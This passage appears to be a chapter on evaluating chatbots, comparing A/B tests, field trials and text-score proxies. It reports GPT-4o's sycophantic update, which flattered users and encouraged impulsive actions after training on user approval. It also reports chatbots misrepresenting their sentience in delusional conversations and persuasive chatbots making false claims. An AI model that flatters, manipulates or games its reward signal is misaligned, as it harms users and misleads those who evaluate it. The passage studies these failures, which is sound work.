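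An A/B test can establish the average effect on the outcomes a company records, among its users, during the test. It cannot show effects on unrecorded outcomes, and the results of a short test may reflect novelty rather than lasting appeal. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long trial of chatbots that either sought a personal relationship with the user or avoided one. In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking version more engaging by 11 percentage points, though no more useful. Its appeal declined with continued use, but it was still more engaging on average over the month. A one-day test would therefore have identified the more engaging version but overestimated its advantage.

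### Usage records

Usage records cover far more people than most trials and cost little to collect, but without random assignment they rarely show why people behaved as they did. Ratings can also mislead, because the few users who give them may be unusually pleased or annoyed.

*Sports Agent* (2026) compares usage of two versions of a system that answers questions about sports data, using records from 30 days in July 2026 for the old version and 30 days in October for the new one. Questions per user rose to 1.36 times the old level, and the share of sessions with at least three questions rose to 1.50 times. The share of users who came back exactly seven days after their first visit rose to 2.39 times the old level.

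The new version may well be better, but the calendar could explain some of the increase. American football teams, for example, play about once a week in October and not at all in July, and a weekly game would bring fans back after exactly seven days with either version. Running both versions in the same month, with random assignment, would have removed this problem. The company also withholds the absolute figures, so the return rate could have risen from 1% to 2.4% or from 20% to 48%.

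### A staggered rollout in customer support

A company that can't run an experiment can still learn something about a system's causal effects by giving it to some people earlier than others. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied such a rollout among 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses. A tool built on GPT-3 suggested replies during their chats with customers. The agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions, so customers were always talking to a person.

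Most of the rollout took place in autumn 2020 and the following winter. Its pace depended largely on two trainers who had other full-time duties, and managers put members of the same team into different training sessions. Some agents therefore had the tool while their colleagues did not.

A simple comparison would have exaggerated the benefit. Agents with the tool resolved 2.5 problems an hour, and agents who never received it resolved 1.7, but the agents who received it had already been resolving 2.0 beforehand. The researchers therefore used a regression:

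Problems resolved per hour by agent i in month t = αᵢ + δₜ + β × AIᵢₜ + γ × Xᵢₜ + error

Here αᵢ is the agent's usual level, which allows for stronger agents getting the tool first. δₜ is the month's effect, which allows for events such as tax season that affect everyone. AIᵢₜ is 1 if the agent has the tool that month and 0 otherwise, Xᵢₜ is the agent's length of service, and β is the tool's estimated effect.

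| Measure | Average before the tool | Change with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Problems resolved per hour | 1.97 | 0.30 more (15%) |
| Average length of a chat | 43 min | 3.7 min shorter |
| Chats per hour | 2.4 | 0.37 more |
| Share of chats resolved | 82% | 1.3 points higher (not significant) |
| Customer satisfaction | 80 | 0.12 points lower (negligible) |

The satisfaction score is the percentage of surveyed customers who would recommend the agent minus the percentage who would not. It hardly changed, so an evaluator who had only the survey would have concluded that the tool did nothing. But the survey may not have detected an improvement, because customers' messages became more polite and fewer customers asked for a supervisor.

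This method assumes that, without the tool, early and late adopters would have changed in the same way over time. That is somewhat doubtful because managers chose who went first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked the assumption by replacing each agent's start date with the date when the tool first reached the agent's team, and found a larger effect of 0.55 problems an hour. A randomized pilot with about 50 agents gave results similar to those of the main analysis. But the researchers had no data on the pilot's control group, so they compared the pilot users with all other agents who lacked the tool.

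The effect also varied between agents. The weakest fifth resolved 36% more problems an hour, while the strongest fifth had no significant gain and slightly lower resolution rates and satisfaction scores. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, shows a similar pattern across five groups of agents. In the first group, apparently the weakest, using an AI assistant cut response times by about 12%. In the fifth, apparently the strongest, response times rose by about 9%, and the share of customers who came back within ten minutes rose by 3.5 percentage points. A company that gave the tool to everyone because of the average gain could make its best agents perform worse.

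Brynjolfsson and colleagues used occasional outages of the GPT-3 tool to see how agents worked without it. During outages, agents still handled chats 15% to 25% faster than before they had the tool, and the gain grew with months of use. Only agents who had closely followed the tool's suggestions from the start showed this gain, which suggests that they had learned from its advice. The estimates are imprecise because outages were rare, and they cover only chat length, not whether the customer's problem was solved.

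### Practice scores and exam scores

Schools offer a clearer test of whether people learn from a chatbot or rely on it, because students take exams without it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

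Only the practice period differed between classes. The control group had just their books and notes. Other classes also had one of two chatbots that used GPT-4. GPT Base was a chat window much like ChatGPT. GPT Tutor had extra instructions to give hints without giving away the answer, and its prompt contained the correct solution and common mistakes. Each chatbot's score below is the control group's average plus that chatbot's estimated effect.

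| Average score (out of 100) | Books and notes only | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with the chatbot where available | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
| Exam, without it | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |

Practice scores were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor than in the control group. On the exam, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than the control group, and those who had used GPT Tutor scored about the same. An evaluator who looked only at practice scores would have recommended both chatbots. The standard error implies that GPT Base lowered exam scores by somewhere between about 1 and 10 points.

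Bastani and colleagues think the harm more likely came from students using the chatbot as a crutch, by asking it for solutions, than from its wrong answers. They asked GPT Base "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, and it was right only 51% of the time. But on problems where its reasoning was often wrong, students scored lower in practice and not detectably lower on the matching exam problem.

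The students misjudged how the tools had affected them. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less or done worse in the exam, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better. Readers in Karasimos and Isard's museum experiment, however, judged their own learning fairly well. Each of them had tried both kinds of text, while the Turkish students had only one version and nothing to compare it with.

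The trial covered one school and a model from 2023, and because each exam came straight after practice, it did not measure what students remembered weeks later. A newer, longer trial in a university course on mathematical proofs also found a gap between assisted and unassisted work. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports that 75 students randomly chosen for early access to a chatbot scored 2.56 points higher on homework than those who had to wait, after allowing for earlier homework. On the next midterm, taken without AI, the early group averaged 69.95 and the other group 71.52, a difference that could easily be chance. The chatbot did no detectable harm, but homework scores alone would have overstated how much it helped students learn.

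Other trials have found gains. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reviews randomised studies that ended with a test taken without AI. In a study of 77 dental students in Cyprus, those who had used ChatGPT for an assignment scored 0.52 standard deviations higher on a surprise test than those who had searched the literature, enough to move an average student to about the 70th percentile. Only 70 of the students sat the test, so the true gain could be anywhere from close to zero to a full standard deviation. In a study of 572 students learning Esperanto in Nottingham, however, ChatGPT made no significant difference, and students who had it attempted fewer practice questions.

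The results of a field trial also depend on the comparison group. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) compared a tutoring model with human tutors in five British schools. Students who had the model's support solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, against 60.7% for those who had only human tutors. The trial was exploratory, with 165 students, and both organisations have an interest in the product.

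*StudentBench* (2026) found equivalent gains from AI and human tutors on questions from the GRE, an entrance test for graduate study. The analysis left out incomplete sessions and those where students made little effort. If students give up more often with one kind of tutor, leaving out those sessions hides part of that tutor's failure. Engagement depth has a similar problem because it doesn't count people who stop using a chatbot.

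### Health care

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested a chatbot at two hospitals in western China. There, 2,069 patients or their carers either saw a specialist as usual or first described the problem to the chatbot, which wrote a report for the doctor. A third group used the chatbot with help from a member of staff and had about the same results as those who used it alone.

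| | Usual care | Chatbot used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Length of consultation | 4.41 min | 3.14 min |
| Patient's time with the chatbot | – | 3.51 min |
| Patients' rating of ease of communication (out of 5) | 3.44 | 3.99 |
| Patients' satisfaction (out of 5) | 3.41 | 3.99 |
| Doctors' rating of the report's value (out of 5) | 1.73 | 3.69 |

Doctors saved about 1.3 minutes per consultation and spent about 0.2 minutes more reading the report. Patients spent about 2.2 minutes more in conversation overall but were more satisfied. The ratings are weaker evidence than the times because patients knew whether they had used the chatbot, and because the report doctors received for the usual-care group contained only the patient's age and sex, so it was very unlikely to be rated highly.

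The intrinsic comparison in the same trial has a similar flaw. Experts rated the chatbot's account of the patient's history at 4.73 out of 5 and the doctors' notes at 2.93, but some of the doctors' notes were blank. Tao and colleagues did not measure whether patients recovered sooner. They detected no difference in doctors' notes between the groups, which suggests that doctors did not simply copy the chatbot but gives no sign of better diagnoses.

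*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Kenya that measured patient outcomes. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who are trained health workers but not doctors, to work with or without a language model that commented on their notes during a consultation. Only the clinical officers used the model. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which experts judged case by case.

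The experts also read 2,000 of the notes. Officers with the model had 1.74 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the model (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure with the model were 0.77 times the odds without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the difference could be due to chance. Patient satisfaction was the same in both groups.

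The raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions, probably because the two groups of patients were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients with the model and 401 without, while another had 90 with and 585 without. If some clinics see sicker patients, the raw percentages partly reflect differences between clinics.

The model worked on the notes as the officers wrote them, so the notes may have improved without much change in care. Tests of prescribing, such as whether patients received the right antibiotics, found no clear difference. Officers also followed the model's advice in full in only 19.5% of the reviewed cases that had triggered its most serious alerts. But the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Its results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, and Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest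 differences in rarer events, such as deaths and hospital admissions, would take more than 100,000 patients. A team that can afford only a small trial may have to rely on expert ratings, which clearly improved in this trial while the effect on patients remained uncertain.

### Real donations

When a system's makers want the user to do something, researchers can measure that action directly, which Belz and Hastie would class as measuring system purpose success. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had 2,888 people take part in typed conversations that usually lasted about ten minutes. Some participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, who tried to persuade them to give to the charity Save the Children. A control group discussed an unrelated topic. Everyone could then donate any part of a £1 bonus.

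Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the chatbot raised it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity, and they received £140 an hour and could win prizes for good results. People also rated the chatbot higher than the canvassers on all 14 questions about how each had tried to persuade them, so in this trial the ratings agreed with the donations.

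In the researchers' experiments on political opinions, participants' ratings did not reflect accuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

The effects faded too. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the donors again about four and a half months later and asked them to make a new decision about donating. Neither the chatbot nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on that decision. In the opinion experiments, the chatbot's effect shrank from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 over five to ten months. An evaluator who measured only the immediate response would have greatly overestimated the lasting change.

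The donations were real, but the setting was halfway between a laboratory experiment and a field trial. The participants had signed up for paid online studies, and they gave from a small bonus they had just received, not from money they had planned to spend.

### Long conversations and return visits

Services can easily count messages and visits, but a high count can mean that people value the system, struggle with it, or depend on it too much. *Modeling shopper interest broadness with entropy-driven dialogue policy* (2025) describes an A/B test with real customers of an online shopping assistant. The new version asked more questions about what shoppers wanted before recommending anything, and the researchers measured engagement as the average number of exchanges per session. Conversations became longer, but the increase in sales was not statistically significant. Asking more questions almost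 inevitably makes conversations longer, so the added length isn't evidence that shoppers valued the questions.

In customer support, Brynjolfsson and colleagues treated shorter chats as an improvement, and the Alibaba researchers tracked customers who returned within ten minutes because an early return can mean that the first answer failed. *Sports Agent* counts a return after seven days as success. Both approaches can be reasonable, because a customer with a broken payroll program wants to finish and leave, while a sports fan may enjoy asking more. A general chatbot serves both kinds of user, so the same measurement needs to be interpreted differently for each.

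Dependence is harder to detect because in the logs it looks like loyalty. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the conversations of people who became caught up in delusions while talking to chatbots, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. On average, conversations continued more than twice as long after a message from either side expressing romantic interest as after other messages, and more than 50% longer after a message in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. These are correlations, and people who are already deeply involved may both write romantic messages and stay longer. Still, a company that judged its chatbot by conversation length would have rated these conversations among its best.

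Short conversations are just as ambiguous. Someone who leaves a timetable service after one reply may have found the departure time or given up. To tell which, an evaluator has to link the record to an outcome, for example by checking whether a reported fault came back or by later asking a sample of users whether they caught the train. Bastani and colleagues could distinguish learning from dependence only because they took the chatbot away before the exam.

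### A flattering update that users liked

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become too eager to please. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the matter, reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

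OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the update had passed. The company had run offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to fixed sets of prompts on subjects such as mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. These generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. In an A/B test with a small number of users, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers side by side, and patterns of use suggested that people liked the new model. Some of the company's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but none of the tests tracked flattery specifically. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

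In the update, OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training as a reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to increase. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The A/B test then relied partly on the same kind of ratings. If users tend to approve of flattery, training on their approval produces more of it, and the result looks like an improvement in a test based on approval.

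Users probably did like the model, as the A/B test indicated, since laboratory experiments have also found that people rate flattering answers highly in some settings. OpenAI's mistake was to treat their approval as sufficient evidence that the model was good for them. The company's account is the only detailed one and contains no figures, so outsiders can't judge how strong the positive signals were or how much each change contributed. OpenAI said it would add pre-release tests for flattery, let volunteers try new versions earlier, and hold back a release over concerns about behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

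### The tested system and the one people use

A test for flattery can miss it if the system tested differs from the one people use. Researchers usually send their prompts through the model's programming interface (API), which lets a program put thousands of questions to the model directly. Most people use a website or an app instead, where the company adds hidden instructions and other software around the model.

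Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their websites and programming interfaces between March and May 2026. They used nine benchmarks, asked every question five times and submitted it by both routes within seconds. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points lower through the websites, with gaps of 1.9 to 4.6 points for individual systems. Answers were also less consistent through the websites, where two attempts at the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time, compared with 96.9% through the programming interfaces.

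These scores from two of the benchmarks show that some systems changed rank. WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out what a word in a sentence refers to, and BBQ tests for social bias.

| | Programming interface | Website |
|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.4% | 88.3% |
| WinoGrande: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87.3% | 89.0% |
| BBQ: GPT 5.4 Thinking | 92.8% | 90.8% |
| BBQ: GPT 5.3 Instant | 91.5% | 93.9% |

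On one benchmark, where the systems' scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, tests through the programming interface and tests through the systems' websites produced almost identical rankings (a correlation of 0.96). On MMLU, where all the scores lay between about 92% and 96%, the two rankings were nearly unrelated (0.11). Tests through the programming interface can therefore identify a much better system, but they are a poor guide to which of two similar systems will do better on its website.

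The largest gap was on the flattery benchmark, which uses stories in which people ask whether they were in the wrong. Each story has two versions with the blame reversed, and a model that takes the writer's side in both is flattering the writer. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points worse on its website than through the programming interface, and Gemini 3 Flash Fast scored 19.0 points worse. For these two systems, a developer who tested only through the programming interface would have underestimated how often users receive flattering answers.

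Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the websites' behaviour by adding hidden instructions that had become public. This made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the websites', but it left the gap in accuracy almost unchanged (6.4 points instead of 6.5, ignoring direction). Changing the settings for randomness and the amount of reasoning did not reliably close the gap either.

The researchers could not confirm that both routes led to the same model, so some of the gap may come from companies running different versions. To make the comparison fair, they turned off memory and, where possible, tools such as web search, which people normally leave on. Search might raise the website's accuracy, and memory might make its flattery worse. Testing through the website is also slow because the researchers limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours, and they cut six of the benchmarks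 from 28,659 questions to 858.

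## When a text score can stand in for an outcome

Few teams can run a field trial for every new version of a system, so most use a proxy, an easier measure that stands in for the outcome they care about. A score for a system's replies can serve as a proxy if better replies lead to better outcomes and someone has measured that link well enough to rely on it.

### From the reply to the result

A person who asks a chatbot for help usually succeeds only if several things go right in turn. The simplest model has three steps and multiplies their probabilities:

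P(success) = f × a × u

Here f is the probability that the user supplies the facts the system needs, a is the probability that the system answers well given those facts, and u is the probability that the user acts on a good answer. Testing the model alone measures only a, because the tester supplies every fact and nobody has to act on the answer.

In a hypothetical comparison, system A writes one long, technical answer to the user's first message. System B asks a question or two and then replies briefly, but makes more mistakes.

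| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| User supplies the needed facts (f) | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| System answers well, given the facts (a) | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| User adopts the good answer (u) | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| User succeeds (f × a × u) | 0.24 | 0.45 |

System A would score 15 points higher than the other system on a model-alone test, but its users succeed about half as often. Giving perfect answers would raise its success rate to only 25%, while getting the facts from 60% of users instead of 50% would raise it to 28.5%.

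A text score ranks two systems correctly when f and u are the same for both. This condition is plausible when a developer corrects some wrong train times in a database without changing the system's questions or wording. It is less plausible when the developer replaces the language model with one that writes in a different style.

In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) divided the gap in Bean and colleagues' medical study into similar steps. They started from the models' success at naming a relevant condition and made the test more realistic one step at a time.

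| Conditions of the test | Relevant condition named | Share kept from the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Model receives the doctors' full description | 95% | |
| Model receives a single message in a participant's words | 83% | 87% |
| Model converses with a participant over several turns | 64% | 77% |
| Participant gives the final answer | 34% | 53% |

Raman and colleagues conclude that a developer could discover the first two losses, 31 points in all, by testing the model on real users' messages and conversations. The last 30 points appear only when someone records what people decide, so better test questions would not reveal them. The sizes of the losses are approximate, because the split between the first two depends on the order of the changes, and because by Bean and colleagues' own count a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, not 64%.

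The product model also leaves out users who succeed without a good answer from the system. Chang and colleagues looked at exam questions that a model almost always got wrong alone but that a user of the same model got right. In about half of these cases (49% with GPT-4o and 43% with Llama 3.1 8B), the model had given the user the correct answer after all. In the rest, users found the right answer themselves. If r is the probability of succeeding by such another route, the model becomes

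P(success) = f × a × u + (1 − f × a × u) × r

With r at 0.3 for both invented systems, the success rates are 47% and 61%, so the gap shrinks from 21 points to 15. This may partly explain why two models that were 25 points apart on their own were only 5 to 9 points apart when people used them.

### Too few systems

Evaluators rarely measure each step. More often they calculate the correlation between a score and an outcome across several systems and check whether it is significant. Belz and Gatt did this with 15 systems. One of their correlations, between minimality (how often a description was as short as it could be) and reading time, was 0.18. To find which true correlations are compatible with such a result, statisticians convert r to a scale on which its sampling error is nearly constant:

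z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

standard error of z = 1 / √(n − 3)

For r = 0.18, z is 0.182, and with 15 systems the standard error is 0.289. The 95% interval for z is 0.182 ± 1.96 × 0.289, or −0.384 to 0.748, which converts back to correlations of −0.37 to 0.63. The data are compatible with minimal descriptions being anywhere from somewhat quicker to much slower to read, so the lack of a significant correlation among 15 systems is weak evidence that there is none. Narrowing the interval to about 0.2 in each direction would take more than 90 systems.

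High correlations are just as uncertain when there are few systems. Takanobu and colleagues tested five systems with both simulated and real users, and the two sets of average success rates correlate at 0.84, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.99. The main comparison of coding assistants by Mozannar and colleagues has only three systems, so n − 3 is zero and the formula gives no interval.

Even companies that run many A/B tests can have too few to establish whether an offline score predicts the results. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compares scores on five offline benchmarks with A/B results for 20 candidate versions of a model that suggests code edits. None of the correlations it displays was significant after a correction for testing many pairs of measures, and the paper reasonably treats them as hypotheses. Even without that correction, a correlation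 across all 20 candidates would have to exceed about 0.44 to be significant at the 5% level.

### Noisy measurements

Random error in either measure also weakens a correlation. The attenuation formula gives the size of the effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the outcome)

The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance that comes from real differences rather than chance. In *ChatBench*, only a few people answered each question with each chatbot, so luck affected every question's success rate. To find out how far luck alone could lower the correlation, Chang and colleagues simulated users who were exactly as accurate on each question as the chatbot working alone. They drew as many simulated answers to each question as they had real ones, then correlated the simulated success rates with the chatbot's accuracy.

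Without luck, the correlation would have been 1. Over 100 repetitions it fell between 0.88 and 0.94, so this range is the ceiling for the real correlation, which was about 0.45. Dividing 0.45 by a ceiling of 0.90 gives an estimated true correlation of 0.50, so noise explains little of the gap between 0.45 and 1. The ceiling may be somewhat too high, because luck affects success rates near 50% more than those near 0% or 100%, and real users' rates may be closer to 50% than the chatbot's. But even if luck caused half the variance in users' results, the true correlation would be about 0.64.

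Noise matters more in A/B tests of small changes. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone* (Schultzberg, 2026), a paper from Spotify, gives the example of an invented customer-support chatbot. The true effects of a team's changes on the share of problems solved have a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, and each A/B test has a standard error of 0.3 points. The reliability of the outcome is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5, and that of the text score is 0.8. If changes in the score really explain 60% of the variance in outcomes, the team will see only 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 24% in the company's records and might discard a useful score.

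A larger test reduces noise but does not remove bias. Suppose that 63% of the old version's replies are good and 65% of the new version's are. A model judge passes 90% of the old version's good replies but 87% of the new version's, perhaps because it is biased toward the old version's style, and it passes 5% of the bad replies from each. It then passes 0.90 × 0.63 + 0.05 × 0.37 = 58.55% of the old replies and 0.87 × 0.65 + 0.05 × 0.35 = 58.30% of the new ones. The pass rate falls by 0.25 points although the share of good replies rises by two points, and a larger test would only measure that fall more precisely.

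### Too few users

Studies of outcomes often have too few users to detect a modest difference. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The number 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Detecting 60% against 80% takes about 80 people per group, and 60% against 70% takes about 350. For 60% against 65%, the number is about 1,470.

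In the restaurant experiment, Hastie and colleagues compared 365 calls using one version with 299 using the other and found success rates of 60.8% and 61.2%. The standard error of the difference is 3.8 points, so the 95% interval extends about 7.5 points in each direction, and either version could have been about seven points better than the other. The uncertainty is probably larger than this because each participant made several calls.

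When intrinsic and extrinsic evaluations disagree, the cause may be sample size. A team can easily score thousands of replies, but far fewer people take part in the outcome study, so it will often find a significant difference in the text and none in the outcome. An evaluator should report a confidence interval for the difference in outcomes, since "no difference" could mean a difference of less than one point or less than ten.

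### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have studied proxies for decades, which they call surrogate endpoints, such as a laboratory reading used in place of survival in a drug trial. In a well-known failure, doctors expected drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats to save lives, because patients with more of these heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die. Trials in the late 1980s found that the drugs increased deaths. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes this as the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment makes the outcome worse even though it improves a surrogate associated with that outcome.

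In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter standard than correlation. As Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, explain, he required that a test for a treatment effect on the surrogate should also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. His main criterion is that the surrogate captures the whole effect of the treatment:

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

Here T is the true outcome, S is the surrogate and Z is the treatment. Once we know the surrogate's value, the treatment a patient received should not help us predict the outcome. For dialogue systems, users in conversations with the same text score should succeed equally often whichever system they used. The invented systems above fail this test, since users adopt 50% of System A's answers and 70% of System B's when the answers are equally good.

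In a trial in Turkish schools by Bastani and colleagues, a chatbot without safeguards raised students' practice scores but lowered their exam scores. This looks like a surrogate paradox, because students who do well in practice presumably tend to do well in the exam too.

*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for reporting trials, describes Prentice's criterion as conceptually important but of limited use in practice. One difficulty is that an evaluator has to show that treatments with equal surrogate values don't differ in outcome, and a small study can easily miss a real difference.

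Later methods therefore use many trials and test separately whether patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes, and whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. A proxy must pass the second test. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains how the results can differ. A cancer drug may shrink tumours but also be toxic, and the toxicity affects survival without affecting the surrogate. Similarly, a version of a dialogue system with more accurate replies may also be slower or harder to follow. In Giuliani and colleagues' robot experiment, satisfaction and performance were correlated across people, but changing the robot's wording improved only the satisfaction ratings.

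For a chatbot, each change to the system corresponds to a drug trial. Schultzberg proves that either relationship can hold without the other, and tests the method on 183 headline experiments run by a news site. A model judge rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. The ratings and the click rates were both fairly reliable (0.93 and 0.74), yet after correction for noise, changes in the rating explained only 2.3% of the variance in clicks. Schultzberg chose a judge that did not target clicks, so the weak result is unsurprising, but it shows that a reliable score can still be a poor proxy.

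Mixing different kinds of change can also make a poor proxy look good. Schultzberg constructs two groups of changes with no relationship between score and outcome within either group, yet the squared correlation across both groups is 0.81. This could happen if a company pooled minor rewordings with replacements of the whole model. The new models would have higher scores and better outcomes than the rewordings, even if the score did not predict outcomes within either group.

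### When developers optimise for the score

A text score that tracks an outcome today can stop tracking it once developers try to raise the score. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies this idea, known as Goodhart's law, to AI benchmarks, which developers can exploit once they become targets.

Picking the version with the highest text score is enough to make an improvement look larger than it is. Suppose the score is the sum of two unrelated parts, how much a version's replies help and how much they appeal to the judge for other reasons, such as length. If both parts are normally distributed and vary equally, then on average only half of the chosen version's lead over the others comes from more helpful replies.

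Training on a proxy can do more damage, because it can move a system outside the range in which anyone checked the proxy. In the study of programmers by Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues, the average length of a reply ranged from 51 to 548 words across conversations, and the fitted formula predicted more satisfaction for shorter replies. For a system with five-word replies, the formula predicts satisfaction about 0.7 standard deviations above average, and it predicts that ten more unprompted suggestions per conversation would add another 1.9. Neither change would make an answer more accurate, so the researchers warn against training on the formula.

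The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users had this problem too, because users' ratings influenced both its training and the A/B test OpenAI used in approving it. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping at least one measure, preferably an outcome, out of training. Like a simulated user, the proxy also needs rechecking against real outcomes after each substantial round of training.

### The case for scoring text

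Text scores are still useful, partly because they are cheap and repeatable. An evaluator can ask two versions of a system the same thousand questions, so differences in difficulty between questions cancel out. People who repeat a task with the second version already have experience with it, and a study that assigns different people to each version has to average out the differences between those people.

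Scores and close reading also locate faults. An outcome study might show that only 24% of System A's users succeed, but not which step fails. In the restaurant experiment, Hastie and colleagues found the invented "neighbourhood favourite" by comparing a sentence with the data behind it, which the callers could not do.

Scoring against expert answers also catches errors that users miss, such as the wrong file names that programmers accepted from GitHub Copilot. Other errors are so rare that a study will probably miss them. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation in a thousand, a study with 300 conversations has a 26% chance of including at least one such case. A tester can instead write prompts that provoke the behaviour before the public is at risk.

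There is also some evidence that well-made text scores predict outcomes. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a bank with over 100 million customers, develops chatbots. The team tuned a model judge to match human ratings of replies only after the human raters had reached a minimum level of agreement. Versions that passed the judge went on to an A/B test. For questions about card delivery, the new chatbot's satisfaction score (again based on recommendations) was 37 points higher than earlier versions', and the share of requests resolved without a person was 29 points higher. The offline scores correlated strongly with these outcomes.

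Gains that large are easier to predict than small differences, so Nubank's result does not show that its scores could rank two nearly equal versions. Gupta and colleagues point out that a chatbot can raise its satisfaction score by passing every hard case to a person, so they track both outcomes. One of the bank's five chatbots resolved slightly fewer requests than before because some calls to the language model failed, a fault that scoring its replies would not have detected.

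### Using both kinds together

Evaluators can reasonably test the text first and pay for studies with people only for questions that text scores cannot answer. Tests on fixed prompts can rule out versions that make false or dangerous statements, whatever their average score. In the procedure that Raman and colleagues propose for the next stages, the evaluator lists the ways in which the test differs from real use, collects a small sample of real conversations, and measures how much performance drops on them. If the drop is large, the developer improves the system. The evaluator runs an experiment or a randomised trial on what users decide only after these steps, concentrating on the assumptions that matter most and have the least evidence behind them.

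A study with people should record all three steps of the product model. Transcripts show whether the user supplied the facts and whether the system answered well, and the user's final answer shows whether they adopted the system's answer. The evaluator then learns how many users succeeded and which step to fix. A short questionnaire can measure the user's experience, which the three steps don't cover.

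Companies that run many A/B tests can use the results to calibrate a text score. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, did this for an assistant at Meta. They trained a classifier to predict whether a user would come back within six hours, had each new version of the assistant reply in the same 4,832 conversations, and scored the replies with the classifier. A regression converted differences in score into predicted changes in engagement over seven days. After finalizing the method, they tested it on 113 comparisons from eight later experiments.

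| | Classifier score alone | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for predicting significant changes in engagement | 34.3% | 81.1% |
| Predictions in the wrong direction | 31 | 0 |

The agreement was strongest when the two versions used models of different capability and weaker otherwise. Many of the 113 comparisons also share a version, so they provide less evidence than 113 independent comparisons would. The score was calibrated against engagement, which can rise because users depend on a system too much, so a higher score can also reflect overdependence. Li and colleagues use the score to choose which versions to A/B test, and they still base release decisions on the test results.

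Schultzberg calculates when a team could skip the A/B test. In the support chatbot example, the team accepts a 10% risk that a change it releases does not help. It can then release a change without an A/B test if the text score rises by at least 2.94 points, and reject one if the score falls by at least 3.02. Only 14% of changes qualify for release and 6% for rejection, so 80% still need an A/B test, even though the score explains 60% of the true variance in outcomes. If the score's standard error is two points instead of one, the threshold for release rises to 5.18 points.

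Once a team stops testing the changes with the highest scores, it no longer learns whether high scores still lead to good outcomes. Schultzberg proposes A/B testing a random share of those changes anyway.
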